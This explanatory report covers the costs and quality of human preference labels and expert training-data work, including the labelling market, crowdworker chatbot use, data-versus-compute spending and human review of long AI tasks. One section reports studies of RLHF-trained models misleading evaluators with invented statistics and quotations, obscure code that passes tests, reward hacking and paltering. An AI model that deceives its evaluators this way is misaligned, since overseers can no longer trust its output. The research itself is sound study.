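The *PLURAL* dataset (2026) avoids most new labelling by reusing the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. Language models turn people's survey answers into about 500,000 preference examples for 20 of those countries. Reusing the survey is far cheaper than paying people in 20 countries to compare answers. Training on the examples brought models up to 27.7% closer to a country's survey answers than strong alternatives did. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. But someone's view on religion in a survey doesn't necessarily predict which chatbot answer they would choose, and the human test covered only three of the 20 countries.

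### One average or several models?

A developer with labels from several groups can pool them to train one reward model or train a separate one for each group. Pooling is cheaper and uses every label, which reduces random error. It also suits questions with a factual answer, where a group that disagrees is probably mistaken. In their survey of 70 papers, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept that averaging can be useful when a system has to settle on one action.

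They also warn that narrow groups contain fewer respondents and encourage stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues' survey supports the concern about stereotypes, because people in the same country disagreed so much that a reward model for "Indian preferences" would be wrong about many Indians.

Pooling annotators' preferences can turn a small majority's choice into a rule for everyone. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a secular message of condolence and 40% a religious one. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns to predict this 60% preference, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means scoring the secular message about 0.4 higher. Training the language model to get higher scores then shifts it towards the secular message for all users. The penalty that keeps the model near its starting point slows this shift, but the method is not designed to produce a 60–40 split.

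An average can also be correct while every group's result is wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses answer A 80% of the time and a second group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but misses by 60 points in each group. PRISM suggests that an average can hide a group's loss in practice too. Letting 100 white Americans choose the model gave better average results for the whole population than letting a representative 100 choose, but non-white participants were worse off.

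No formula removes the conflict between groups of annotators. Lambert points to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight each group gets. Pooling the labels also sets these weights, because the groups that supplied the most labels count the most.

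A sensible compromise is to pool labels by default and model groups separately only on questions where enough ratings show a lasting difference. Developers can keep that option open at little cost by recording who gave each label. Anthropic's early public dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, by Zhang and colleagues' count, but doesn't identify who made each one, so nobody can use it to check whether those people disagreed in consistent ways. For many personal matters, a group model isn't necessary because the user can say what kind of answer they want.

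### How bad labels raise the real price

Both calculations assume that annotators do the work themselves and make an honest effort. If a fifth of judgements are random clicks from people rushing to finish, average accuracy falls from 75.5% to about 70%, and a majority of three is right 79% of the time instead of 85%. Getting back to roughly 85% takes five judgements, which raises the price per usable pair from $5.00 to $8.33.

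If someone passes a screening test and then lends the account to a friend, the buyer pays for skills the friend may not have. If one person gives the same answer from two accounts, that person decides any three-way vote that includes both, so the buyer pays for three judgements but the result is only as accurate as that one person's answer.

Unclear instructions make even careful annotators disagree. In an experiment in *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference that weighed helpfulness and safety together. When they judged the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. By the equation above, accuracy would be about 81% for helpfulness, compared with 74% for the overall preference. Two questions probably take less than three times as long to answer as one, so splitting the question may be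 a better use of money than tripling the number of annotators.

If two of three annotators ask the same chatbot which answer is better and copy its reply, the chatbot's choice wins the majority vote, and the buyer has paid human wages for an AI label. The copying also raises agreement between annotators, which is the usual check on quality, so the data looks better than it is.

Researchers first measured crowd workers' use of chatbots in writing tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and compared its classifications with a record of the workers' keystrokes. The program attributed between 33% and 46% of the summaries to a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. It classified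 all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human, which suggests few false alarms. But the study had only 44 workers and 46 summaries, and the task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

Newer figures depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found that chatbot use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of around 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work. This figure is higher than Xu and Malkin's for Prolific, but it measures something different because it includes anyone who had used a model even once. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) estimates that AI wrote about 31% of answers in studies after 2022, but it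 relied on language models to detect them, and these can misclassify human writing as AI-generated.

Programs that complete whole tasks without a person seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a comparison of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, found automated respondents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific ran the study and has an interest in the result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests simple scripted bots. However, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, acknowledges that when his staff ran AI agents through the survey, the agents scored at least as well as the average person on most quality measures. Checks for poor answers would miss such agents.

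AI-assisted responses are also getting harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught people who pasted in a chatbot's text, but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated one particular respondent throughout a survey. Combining several behavioural clues helped, but a person who knows the clues can instruct the agent to avoid them.

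This leaves buyers with a lot of extra work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use, most often because of the writing style or because someone finished suspiciously fast. More than half of the 44 discarded the affected answers, and 17 rejected submissions, at the risk of refusing to pay honest workers. Xu and Malkin reduced chatbot use by measures such as asking workers not to use chatbots and disabling copy and paste, but the data didn't necessarily improve, since workers who want to save effort may find another way to do it.

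It isn't clear how well these findings apply to preference labels. Annotators have less reason to use a chatbot when choosing between two answers, which takes one click, than when writing a paragraph, but a click also leaves no text for a detector to examine. NVIDIA let its annotators search the web but banned language models. It also asked for written reasons, which reviewers can check, but a chatbot would save annotators the most time on that part of the job. Better evidence may come from a planned trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), in which about 3,000 people on Prolific will do a set of tasks that includes data labelling, with their pay varied at random.

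If chatbot use were as common in preference labelling as Xu and Malkin found it to be in surveys, and the buyer could identify and replace every affected judgement, a $5.00 pair would cost about $5.56 on Prolific, where the rate was 10%, and $25 on Mechanical Turk, where it was 80%. Mechanical Turk would then be cheaper only if its workers charged less than about a quarter as much as Prolific's.

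## Why has the market moved from crowds to experts, and how much does it spend?

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, so buyers can no longer choose between it and Prolific. Mercor, based in San Francisco, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Three months before the closure, it had reached a gross run rate of about $2 billion, meaning that it would take in $2 billion over a year at that month's pace, before paying its workers. Mechanical Turk's customers typically paid a few cents a task, while Mercor says its experts earn an average of $111 an hour.

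Mechanical Turk's closure alone doesn't show that experts have replaced the crowd. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon gave no reason beyond an internal "assessment". Krista Pawloski, who did tasks on the platform for years and now organises its workers, said that Amazon had invested less and less in it as many workers left for new rivals. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) adds that AI systems had taken over some of the simple tasks. Both explanations are plausible, and a neglected platform can fail even when demand for crowd work is healthy.

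Both outlets also repeat the claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI. The figure comes from a small summarising experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues and doesn't describe the whole workforce.

Amazon's documentation put Mechanical Turk's workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though the count isn't recent. The workers had about five weeks' warning of the closure. Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk is closing. The workers who built AI are still here* (2026) reports that only a fraction of workers and customers saw the banner announcing it, and that most of the workers its author met heard the news from one another.

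Crowd work continues on Prolific, where most participants are still not experts. Experts now make up 30% of participants there, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

### What the experts do

The strongest reason for the shift is a change in what developers want to buy. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article about Mercor's workers, describes a worry that spread through the industry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because code can be checked automatically. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write down in detail what makes one good.

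The article describes two Mercor projects through the experience of a former journalist and marketer, under the pseudonym Katya. In the first, several hundred people invented user requests, wrote an ideal answer to each and then listed the criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. In the second, she graded a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. By her account, she did not have to choose between two answers in either project.

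Rubrics are a good use of expensive workers because each rubric can be reused. If a lawyer on Mercor's average pay spends three hours writing one request and its rubric, and the buyer's overhead factor is 1.5, the rubric costs about $500. The same money would buy about 18 usable preference pairs at $28 each, if three people each spent three minutes judging every pair. A language model can apply the finished rubric to thousands of new answers while another model trains. The pairs provide only 18 comparisons, though a reward model can learn something general from them. But a bad rubric causes the same mistake in every answer graded with it.

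Other experts write problems that a model gets wrong. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business article from September 2026, describes professionals who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems, check that the model fails, and correct its answer. These problems can go out of date quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for the data company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but when he tries them on the latest ChatGPT, he gets an answer within half an hour.

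Developers also buy environments where models can practise. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026). A model might learn to file an expense claim in a copy of an accounting program. People still have to build the copy and decide what counts as a correctly filed claim, but nobody has to compare two attempts.

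Experts still do some preference labelling. Surge AI is known for RLHF and expert preference data, and some of Mercor's contractors rate a model's output. Katie Williams, a video editor interviewed in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* in January 2026, captioned clips and scored AI-generated videos. But the vendors' reported revenue isn't split by type of work, so it gives only an upper limit on what developers spend on preference labels. The few jobs described here suggest the true figure is well below that limit.

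### What the work pays

Pay for what recruiters call "AI training" varies more than thirtyfold. The rates in the table are advertised rates, except those marked "average".

| Work | Pay per hour | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's guide to industry pay, in Dagens PS, September 2026 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's summary of data from Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed, in Dagens PS, September 2026 |
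| Video editor | Up to $45 | A Mercor listing, in Mint, January 2026 |
| Average on Mercor | $111 | Mercor's page for experts, in Dagens PS, September 2026 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Bloomberg, relayed by PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Mercor's listings, in Dagens PS, September 2026 |
| Physician | $110–250 | Mercor's network for physicians, in Dagens PS, September 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Bloomberg, relayed by PYMNTS, October 2026 |
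| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | Bloomberg, relayed by PYMNTS, October 2026 |

Mechanical Turk's rates aren't directly comparable to these hourly rates because the platform's customers paid by the task. Five cents for a 30-second task comes to $6 an hour, but only if the next task is available immediately.

The $400 is the top of the range for one speciality and is not representative of lawyers in general. Mercor's ordinary listings for lawyers stop at $150, and an Italian lawyer told Fast Company that his assignments start at about $80. Mercor produced both averages, and it benefits when its own figure looks high beside the industry's. The $31 comes from American job sites and may include salaried staff, while the $111 is for Mercor's contractors. Foody gave Fast Company a figure of about $125.

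A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income, because most of these people seem to work few hours. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, or $28 million a week. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so each earns roughly $930 on average. At $111 an hour, that is a little over eight hours' work. This is a rough estimate because the figures may come from different months, but they would have to be very wrong for the average to be a full-time week.

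Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If 30,000 of them work in a given week, based on the company's other figures, that is fewer than one in a hundred.

### What workers say they earn

Katya found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting that paid $45 an hour or more. She had an interview with an AI system, waited several weeks for an offer, and agreed to a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said the client had cancelled it. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. When her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, she had 45 minutes to sign the contract and join an introductory call, and she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

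Unpaid time like this lowers the real wage. Someone who spends five unpaid hours on interviews and tests and then gets ten hours of work at $45 an hour has earned $30 an hour overall, about what the average AI trainer earns. If the project ends after five hours of work, they have earned $22.50 an hour.

Some people report much worse. Dagens PS collected several complaints:

- The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that a company was recruiting Swedish-speaking annotators with a promise of €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described pay of around €3.
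- A worker on the review site Trustpilot said that a company had closed their account over cheating, which the worker denied, and kept $3,000 in earnings.
- People on Reddit complain repeatedly about unpaid tests and about interviews that lead nowhere.

The listings and the complaints are both biased samples, because recruiters advertise the best rate they might pay and people with a grievance are more likely to post a review. Some contractors are satisfied, including Arshom Foroutan, a physician who has worked through Mercor for a year and says it pays him as much per hour as medicine does. A payroll survey that covered unpaid hours would show how common each experience is.

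Foody says that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Other workers can still face the reported waits and cancelled projects, because a shortage of dermatologists doesn't help an unemployed copywriter. Demand also comes in bursts, since a laboratory may want three hundred writers for a fortnight and none afterwards. The vendor can meet such an order only if many people are waiting for work, and they bear most of the cost of waiting.

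A weak job market makes it easier to recruit experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who annotate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them have few alternatives that pay as well.

Higher pay hasn't stopped some annotators from using chatbots to do the job, either. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing so.

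### Where a client's dollar goes

The best evidence on Mercor's finances comes from documents seen by The Information, a technology news site. Its July 2026 report, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. A Chinese summary of the report by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, gives the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025, which would make Mercor's growth look much slower than it was.

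According to the summary, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts the contractors' share at 60–70%.

So contractors received around 67 cents of each dollar that clients paid in that quarter, and Mercor kept 33 cents. The company uses its share to pay about 400 full-time staff, recruit and check contractors, and run AI models. Foody says it spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries.

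These figures support the overhead factor of 1.5 used in the $5 example, since a dollar billed for every 67 cents of pay is a factor of 1.49. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 67 cents goes to contractors who review other people's work.

Mercor expects its gross margin to rise to 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If it sold only hours of work and paid $111 for each, the hourly price to clients would rise from about $166 at today's margin to $206 next year and $252 in 2030. But it could also reach those margins by selling the same product to several customers. An environment that copies an accounting program is expensive to build but costs very little to sell again, and Mercor already offers ready-made datasets. The company could therefore meet its forecast without cutting pay or raising hourly prices, though either would help.

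Mercor depends on few customers. Developers of general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March, but Mercor kept growing. The company forecasts that such developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks, software firms and other businesses pay to test and train their own models. It gave this forecast to potential investors while raising money, which gave it an incentive to be optimistic.

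### How large the market is

Three vendors account for much of the reported revenue:

| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion, year not stated | About $24 billion, an estimate by Forbes |
| Scale AI | About $870 million in 2024, with $2 billion expected for 2025 | About $29 billion, June 2025 |

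Mercor has grown further since June. It had told investors to expect a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and it passed that figure early. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports Foody's claim of $250 million in gross sales in the latest month, the basis for his $3 billion run rate. A run rate can make a fast-growing company look larger than its actual revenue would. When Mercor's run rate passed $2 billion in June, its revenue for the previous six months was less than a third of that amount.

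*A Stargate for Data*, a July 2026 essay by willdepue, estimates that spending across all vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' internal work. The essay gives no breakdown or source for this number, but the order of magnitude agrees with the vendors' own figures. It forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, arguing that free text on the internet is running out and that the last few percent of a profession's tasks are worth paying heavily for. Spending would have to nearly double every year to reach that level.

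At least one large buyer, OpenAI, has planned to spend less on training data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which the cost of acquiring the data falls from an annual figure of $500 million. It's unclear which year that figure is for, and the forecast may cover licences for publishers' archives as well as human labour. Mercor's sales since then suggest that any such plan is out of date.

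### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train that year's leading models. The two costs differ in scope, so the ratio does not show that human work is the main expense in laboratories' whole budgets for building AI.

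Zhu and Kang estimated the cost of labelling by adding up the estimated revenue of large vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. This total includes sales to all customers, for any model. Their total for computing covers only the final training runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They state this limit in a footnote and call the result a marginal cost. But a laboratory runs many experiments before the final run, and trains models that it never releases. The labelling total includes the labels bought for this work, but the computing total leaves out the computing it required.

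The omission is large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's computing costs for 2024 at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion, spread over several years, for research computing. For labelling to have cost 3.1 times the $3 billion alone, vendors would have needed $9.3 billion in revenue in 2024. That is more than the essay's estimate for the entire market two years later, even though the calculation includes only one laboratory's training costs.

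The 88-fold growth in labelling costs that Zhu and Kang report between 2023 and 2024 is even less reliable. They attribute it largely to Mercor, but The Information reported in July 2026 that Mercor's gross revenue two years earlier was just $10 million, about 1% of Scale AI's in 2024. A company that small could hardly have changed the total much, so the 88 is probably an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, in which a tiny company can count as much as a large one. The figure looks high even for Mercor. Sacra, which estimates private companies' revenue, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million a year later, a 35-fold rise. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

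By 2026, total spending on computing is clearly larger than total spending on data. OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. If all data vendors' sales came to $7 billion, they would equal less than two-fifths of that $19 billion. Including other developers' computing would widen the gap.

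Later forecasts don't reverse this. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that is for training, or about $88 billion a year over five years. Even if the whole industry did spend $100 billion on data in 2030, that would be only slightly more than OpenAI's expected average yearly spending on training.

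A narrower version of Zhu and Kang's claim does hold. Teaching an already capable model one more skill can cost more in human work than in computing. In one of their two cases, training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, paying people to produce the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. In the other, SkyRL-SQL, a project that taught a model to write database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price.

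Developers may not have paid those amounts, since the $100 is an assumption and they can get examples from another model instead of from people. The break-even price, above which human data costs more than computing, is more informative. It is $3.57 per example in the MiniMax case and 60 cents in the SkyRL-SQL case. An ordinary preference pair at $5 and a rubric at $500 both exceed these prices. So the claim holds for a short training run on examples that people produce, but not for the cost of building a model from the beginning.

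Spending on staff comes closer to spending on computing than spending on labels does. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and counts experiments as well as final training runs. Hardware accounted for 47–67% of the cost, research and development staff for 29–49%, and energy for 2–6%. Comparing label spending with the cost of final training runs alone therefore leaves out much of the cost of development, including staff and experiments. The breakdown has no separate category for purchased data and predates the boom in expert work, so it can't show what share Mercor's clients now spend on labels.

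### What if developers paid for the text itself?

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write, from scratch, all of the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. This estimate is far higher than the 3.1 figure, and readers can easily mistake it for support for that figure.

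The amount of text explains the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a person writes 1,000 words an hour for $5. A trillion words would then take a billion hours and cost $5 billion, and modern models learn from several trillion. The text comes from books, academic papers, websites and computer code, and most of the people who wrote it received nothing from the developers who used it.

Zhu and Kang estimated actual spending on labels and other data made to order, whereas Kandpal and Raffel estimated hypothetical payments for text that people wrote for other reasons. Kandpal and Raffel's argument is about fairness, as the "should" in their title indicates, and they hope it will lead to ways of paying writers. Their estimates are consistent with a developer spending far more on computing than on annotators.

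The cost of rewriting the text is also a debatable measure of what its authors are owed. A novelist whose book is in the training data has usually been paid by readers already, and might license it to a developer for a small fraction of what writing a new one would cost. Someone who answered strangers' programming questions online may have wanted no payment, or may object to the use at any price. A licence fee would depend on what each side would accept, which can't be worked out from the hours spent writing.

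## What happens when the work is too long or too hard for a person to check?

As models take on bigger tasks, their output takes longer to read, fewer people are qualified to judge it, and the remaining mistakes are harder to see. An annotator can compare two short poems in a minute, but comparing two accounting programs that would each have taken a programmer a week to write takes much longer and requires someone who can read code. The extra time and the shortage of qualified reviewers raise the price of each preference label. The labels also become less useful, because an annotator who misses mistakes trains the reward model to give high scores to answers that only look right.

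### What a longer review costs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes the size of task a model can handle by its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete on half of its attempts. The model itself usually works several times faster.

METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes a statistical correction from March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

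Suppose reviewing a piece of work takes 10% of the time a skilled person would need to do it. A one-hour task then takes six minutes to review, which costs $3.10 at the $31 an hour the average AI trainer earns. A twelve-hour task takes 72 minutes to review, which costs about $133 at Mercor's average of $111 an hour. The second review costs 43 times as much because it takes 12 times as long and the hourly pay is 3.6 times as high.

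| Review time as a share of task time | One-hour task at $31 an hour | Twelve-hour task at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.62 | $27 |
| 5% | $1.55 | $67 |
| 10% | $3.10 | $133 |
| 25% | $7.75 | $333 |
| 50% | $15.50 | $666 |

The 10% is an assumption, but changing it equally for both tasks doesn't affect the 43-fold gap. The gap narrows only if review takes a smaller share of the task's length as tasks get longer. For the twelve-hour task to cost only $3.10 to review, the expert would have to finish in under two minutes.

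Timings from OpenAI suggest that 10% may be too low, at least for careful work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to review Python code, mostly produced by ChatGPT. The median review took about 50 minutes. If that were 10% of the time needed to write the code, the writing would have taken more than eight hours, yet most of the snippets were short. But the contractors were looking for subtle bugs, many of them planted, and had to write up what they found. Someone who only has to pick the better of two programs may need less time.

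Qualified reviewers get scarcer as tasks require more specialized knowledge. The same contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, yet sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as how a particular software library behaves. A buyer who needs someone with that knowledge has to pay more and wait longer for an expert.

These prices cover one reviewer reading one of the two answers in a pair. With three judgements per pair, an overhead factor of 1.5 and 90% of pairs kept, as in the $5 example, each usable pair costs ten times the figure in the table. A pair costs $31 for the one-hour task and $1,332 for the twelve-hour task, and the latter is as much as the expert would earn by doing the task from scratch. Fifty annotators working 30 hours a week would produce 2,250 usable pairs a week for one-hour tasks and 188 for twelve-hour tasks. They would need more than ten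 years to produce 100,000 pairs for twelve-hour tasks.

The twelve-hour figure is uncertain. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would cut the cost of a review to about $80. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When it added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

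A more basic problem with using these horizons to price human review is that no person has to read most of the attempts. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The calculation matters for work of similar length that a program can't score, such as a legal brief or a market analysis. Models may not be able to handle twelve hours of that kind of work yet, since METR finds that they do worse on messier tasks.

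### Can people still see the mistakes?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to find. They recruited 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about a long passage. Each evaluator saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Another ten people, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

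The evaluators judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' errors:

| Task, and what RLHF rewarded | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
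| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model kept its argument consistent and supported it with invented statistics and quotations. On the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to follow, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't making less effort.

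These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which they believe made the training unrealistic and highly vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that, in general, training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them.

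So the before-and-after comparison is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the criticism concerns the training, so the results from before it probably still hold. Evaluators misjudged between 31% and 43% of the original models' output. The time limit explains some of this. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

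Collecting more labels helps little when accuracy is this low. If each annotator is right 59% of the time, as on the reading task with general preferences before RLHF, a majority of three independent annotators is right 64% of the time. If a model's answers are misleading enough that each annotator is wrong 58.5% of the time, the majority is wrong 63% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong more often.

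In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers with a perfect rating of 5 rose to more than 80% after RLHF. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The experiment didn't test whether a careful reader could have found these problems, but people don't always read carefully. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which a model can supply without being right.

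The clearest numbers on how much harder mistakes are to catch as models improve come from AI checkers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one model checked mathematical solutions written by other models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a small, weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models' solutions often contain contradictions, which are easy to notice, while a strong model's error may be a single bad step in an otherwise sound argument. The experiment didn't include human checkers, but they would plausibly find the stronger model's mistakes harder to catch too.

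In experiments, people made many errors when checking recent kinds of AI work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 computer tasks that human annotators had marked as successfully completed by AI agents. Eight were failures under the paper's own guidelines. The sample is small, and some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. *EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors, so there was less doubt about what counted as an error. Experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

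A reviewer may also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, as baggage screeners and other people who inspect for rare faults tend to do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses this to argue that checking accurate output can cost more than checking sloppy output, though it offers no new data. Even if a reviewer misses nothing, each mistake costs more to find when fewer tasks contain one. At the 10% rate, finding each serious mistake costs about $670 in review if one twelve-hour task in five contains one, and $13,300 if one in a hundred does.

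### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies already have to check more AI output than their staff can read. A programmer's colleagues usually review a change before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

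The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The median length of a change had also risen, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number with a comment from a person still rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

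A laboratory that used the company's approvals as training labels would have had a growing supply of labels, but people would have given less attention to each one.

He and colleagues read the company's records as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps human review had never prevented many of these problems. The study's measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

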